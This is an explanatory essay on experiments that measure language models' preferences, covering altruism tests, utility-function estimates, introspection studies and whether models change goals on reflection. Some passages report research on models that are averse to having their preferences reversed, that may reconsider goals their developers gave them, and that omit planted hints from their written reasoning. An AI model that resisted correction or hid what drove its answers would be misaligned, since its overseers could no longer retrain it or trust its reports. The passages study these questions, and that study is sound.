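| How GPT-3.5-turbo saw the choice | Average score when dividing money with a stranger |
|---|---|
| Any division, with prices as "1 point = X units" | 0.997 |
| Eleven divisions to choose from | 0.871 |
| Any division, with prices as "Y points = 1 unit" | 0.698 |

The first and last rows offer the same divisions, so a model with a single utility function over payoffs should make the same choices in both, except when options tie. With the new wording, the model even tended slightly to buy more of whichever payoff cost more. It may have read "4 points = 1 unit" as "1 point = 4 units" and so mistaken the expensive payoff for the cheap one. Researchers could check by having it state both people's payoffs before it confirms a choice. If its score recovered, that would mean its preference had stayed the same and it had got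 the arithmetic wrong.

GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of such tests still depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

No published experiment appears to vary both a model's wealth and the price of giving, which would be needed to test whether models respond to wealth as Ruth does. Several come close. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models decided how much of a sum to give away, but the sums ranged only from $5 to $15, which is narrow for measuring the effect of wealth. The experiment was mainly about emotion, and reasoning models gave more when the researchers induced sadness. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which the other player receives 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up, so the price of giving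 is 4, but the sum is always $100.

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), simulated players had $20, $50 or $80 and could contribute to a common pot. Players in such games get part of their contribution back, so a large contribution may be as much an investment as a gift.

A better experiment would give a model something it can use, such as computing time. Money is less suitable because a model that can't spend it may just guess what a generous person would say. Suppose a model has 40, 100 or 400 minutes of computing time for one user's task and may pass some of it to a stranger's task. Each minute the stranger's task gains would take one minute from the user's task in some trials and half a minute in others. The table shows how many minutes a model would pass on under each of three rules when the exchange is one for one.

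| Allowance | Ruth's utility function | Tom's utility function | Always a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 400 | 120 | 140 | 80 |

Ruth's function is indistinguishable from a habit of giving a fifth when she has 100 minutes at this price, but the two differ by 40 minutes when she has 400.

The researchers would fit a function to the model's choices on half of the budgets and use it to predict choices on the rest, starting a new conversation for each choice. They would also state some allowances in seconds instead of minutes. If the model gave a different share of 6,000 seconds than of 100 minutes, it would be responding to the size of the number rather than to how much time it had. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) already uses neutral rewordings of this kind to estimate models' altruism more reliably.

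In a second version, the allowance would rise from 40 minutes to 400 and fall back to 40 within one conversation. A model with a fixed utility function should then give what it gave at first. If it kept giving more, the researchers could offer 40 minutes in a new conversation. If the extra giving disappeared there, the earlier exchange would have influenced the model's answers without changing the model in any lasting way. To look for a lasting change, the researchers would have to train the model further and repeat the whole experiment.

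### When a model's aims conflict

The most recent evidence on conflicting aims comes from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, three models small enough to run on their own computers. Leaving out a constant, they describe a model's preferences as

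U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + vE

X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's payoff, and E is the effect on the environment. The share of the model's concern for money that goes to its partner is a, and m, e and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment.

Suppose that contributing a token to a common project costs the model a net 0.4 and gives its partner 0.8. If a is 0.5 and only money matters, contributing changes utility by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should contribute. If a is 0, contributing lowers utility by 0.4.

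Abels and colleagues estimated the weights from 15 tests, ten established and five new, in which models divided money or chose between money and environmental benefits. They estimated the weights separately from three games that set a player's own payoff against shared interests. Players contribute to a project in one game, pay to prevent a collective loss in another, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third. With no instructions about what to value, all three models had an a of about 0.5 in the tests but close to 0 in every game. They also gave the environment less weight in the games.

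A move that looks selfish can result from poor planning. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated how far ahead each model looked, how often it repeated its last move and how often it chose at random. They also compared the models' test answers with their play in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted.

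Two explanations remain. The tests may prompt a model to show how generous it is, much as the label in the shop reminded Ruth of child labour, while a game prompts it to win. Or the models may not have worked out how their moves affected their partners, even though they had the rules. Researchers could present a last-round choice as a plain list of payoffs. If the generous answers returned, the word "game" or the surrounding rules would have changed the model's choices, and neither the tests nor the games alone would show what the model prefers in general.

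Telling the models what to value had a strong effect. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 descriptions of characters with different priorities, and the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.83 in the tests and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. Khan and colleagues had much less success when they asked older models to answer like people from particular countries. With one method, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between people in different countries. With a better method, it was about twice as large. Models can probably follow a stated priority more easily than they can infer one from a nationality.

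But even a clear instruction had different effects in different games. Characters who were supposed to care only about the environment should have had a v of 1. Their average was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, 0.88 in the game about contributing to a project and 0.42 in the game about a shared resource. The instruction was the same each time, so the difference came from how the models applied it or how well the formula describes their choices. The formula also cannot represent an agent like Ruth. It is linear in money, so if the payoff gap stays the same, an extra token is worth as much to a rich model as to a poor one.

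Over a long task, a model can appear to drift from one goal to another. Suppose an automated buyer has instructions to order the least polluting supplies, but a shortage forces it to order the cheapest ones fifty times. If it still orders the cheapest when the shortage ends, it may have come to treat low prices as its goal, or it may be copying its past orders. Researchers could delete the record of those orders, keep the instructions and give the model the same choice again. A return to the least polluting supplies would suggest that it had been copying. The games that Abels and colleagues used last at most five rounds, which is too short to reveal much drift.

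### Checking what models report about themselves

It would be simpler to ask a model what it values, but it might just give a plausible guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do better than guess by giving them preferences that nobody could guess. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character's choices followed five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area −40, he prefers a flat that scores 0.9 and 0.8 on these (80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40) to an otherwise identical one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 (80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.1 = 36). The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

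The researchers then collected new choices from the trained models and worked out which weights would best explain them. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before this training, the models' reports barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't account for the result. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their own choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation.

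Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their existing ideas about what each would like, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. It improved the models' reports of their preferences without changing the weights behind these choices. The best result the researchers cite for people is about 0.80.

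Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth in a way that matches those choices, without any process that inspects the weights. The experiments also concern the tastes of characters the models play, and the models might describe these more accurately than whatever guides them when they aren't playing a character.

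Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed a more direct way to check whether a model's report depends on what happens inside it. They find a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, add it while the model is working and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. They can then compare the model's report with what they added. In one example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they added the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

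According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models can sometimes notice and name an injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best. Some models could also use their earlier internal states to distinguish text they had produced from text inserted as if they had written it. The paper calls this introspective ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

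A model that always claimed to notice something would catch every injection, so researchers also need trials without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half of the trials have no injection. False alarms can be almost as common as correct detections. In the basic test in *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probability that the model answered "Yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. If half the trials contained an injection, a "Yes" would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

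According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the evidence that models have special access to their own states is mixed. In one study it covers, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In another, when models used hints that researchers had planted in a question, they mentioned the hints in their written reasoning less than half the time. Even if a model could reliably detect an injected concept, that would be far from knowing its own values, because a concept can be active in a model without influencing what it chooses.

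### What models do when they reflect

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues made an early attempt to measure reflection. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they would rather have in each pair from a set of six cards in the card game Dominion. Some of the preferences were circular. A player who prefers Market to Smithy, Smithy to Village and Village to Market would pay one coin for each swap and end up with the original card and three fewer coins.

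The researchers then pointed out a cycle and asked whether the model wanted to remove it, using six different wordings. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove them every time. The varied wording makes it less likely that GPT-4 simply tended to answer "yes".

GPT-4's answer was about its own preferences, so it expressed something like a second-order desire. Only asking it to choose between the cards again would show whether its choices then changed. Reversing any one of the three preferences would break a cycle of three cards, and consistency alone doesn't favour any of these changes. Cards are also only a means to winning, so a model could correct every cycle without changing any terminal goal.

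An agent that handles long tasks well has to notice when a plan isn't working and reconsider it. Lucassen and colleagues worry that an agent that does this at every level may also reconsider the goals its developers gave it. To measure when models step back, they told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to solve quadratic equations by factoring, when only the quadratic formula would work, and interrupted at intervals to ask whether it was time to switch methods. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it actually switched, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. This fits the idea that more capable models step back at better moments, but the experiment compared only two models on one kind of problem, and neither model had any reason to question a final goal.

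Mazeika and colleagues later added outcomes in which a model would come to reverse one of its current preferences, and compared how much the model valued each outcome with how strong the original preference was. Larger models were more averse to large reversals, as expected from the argument that agents protect their goals. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. A model might rank the reversal of its values low in a written list and still cooperate fully when its developers retrain it.

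In its published constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values on careful reflection. Asking Claude whether it does is a weak test, because training a model on such a document would make it likely to agree. A better test, suggested by Plunkett and colleagues' method, is to compare the values a model endorses with the values that explain its choices in new situations.

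As a control, researchers could also train a second copy of the model on a constitution with different values, then give both copies the same arguments and the same time to reflect. If each copy endorsed its own document equally firmly, the endorsements would result from the training and provide little evidence about the values. If the second copy came to reject part of its document, and its choices changed to match, reflection would have had an effect beyond that of training on the document.
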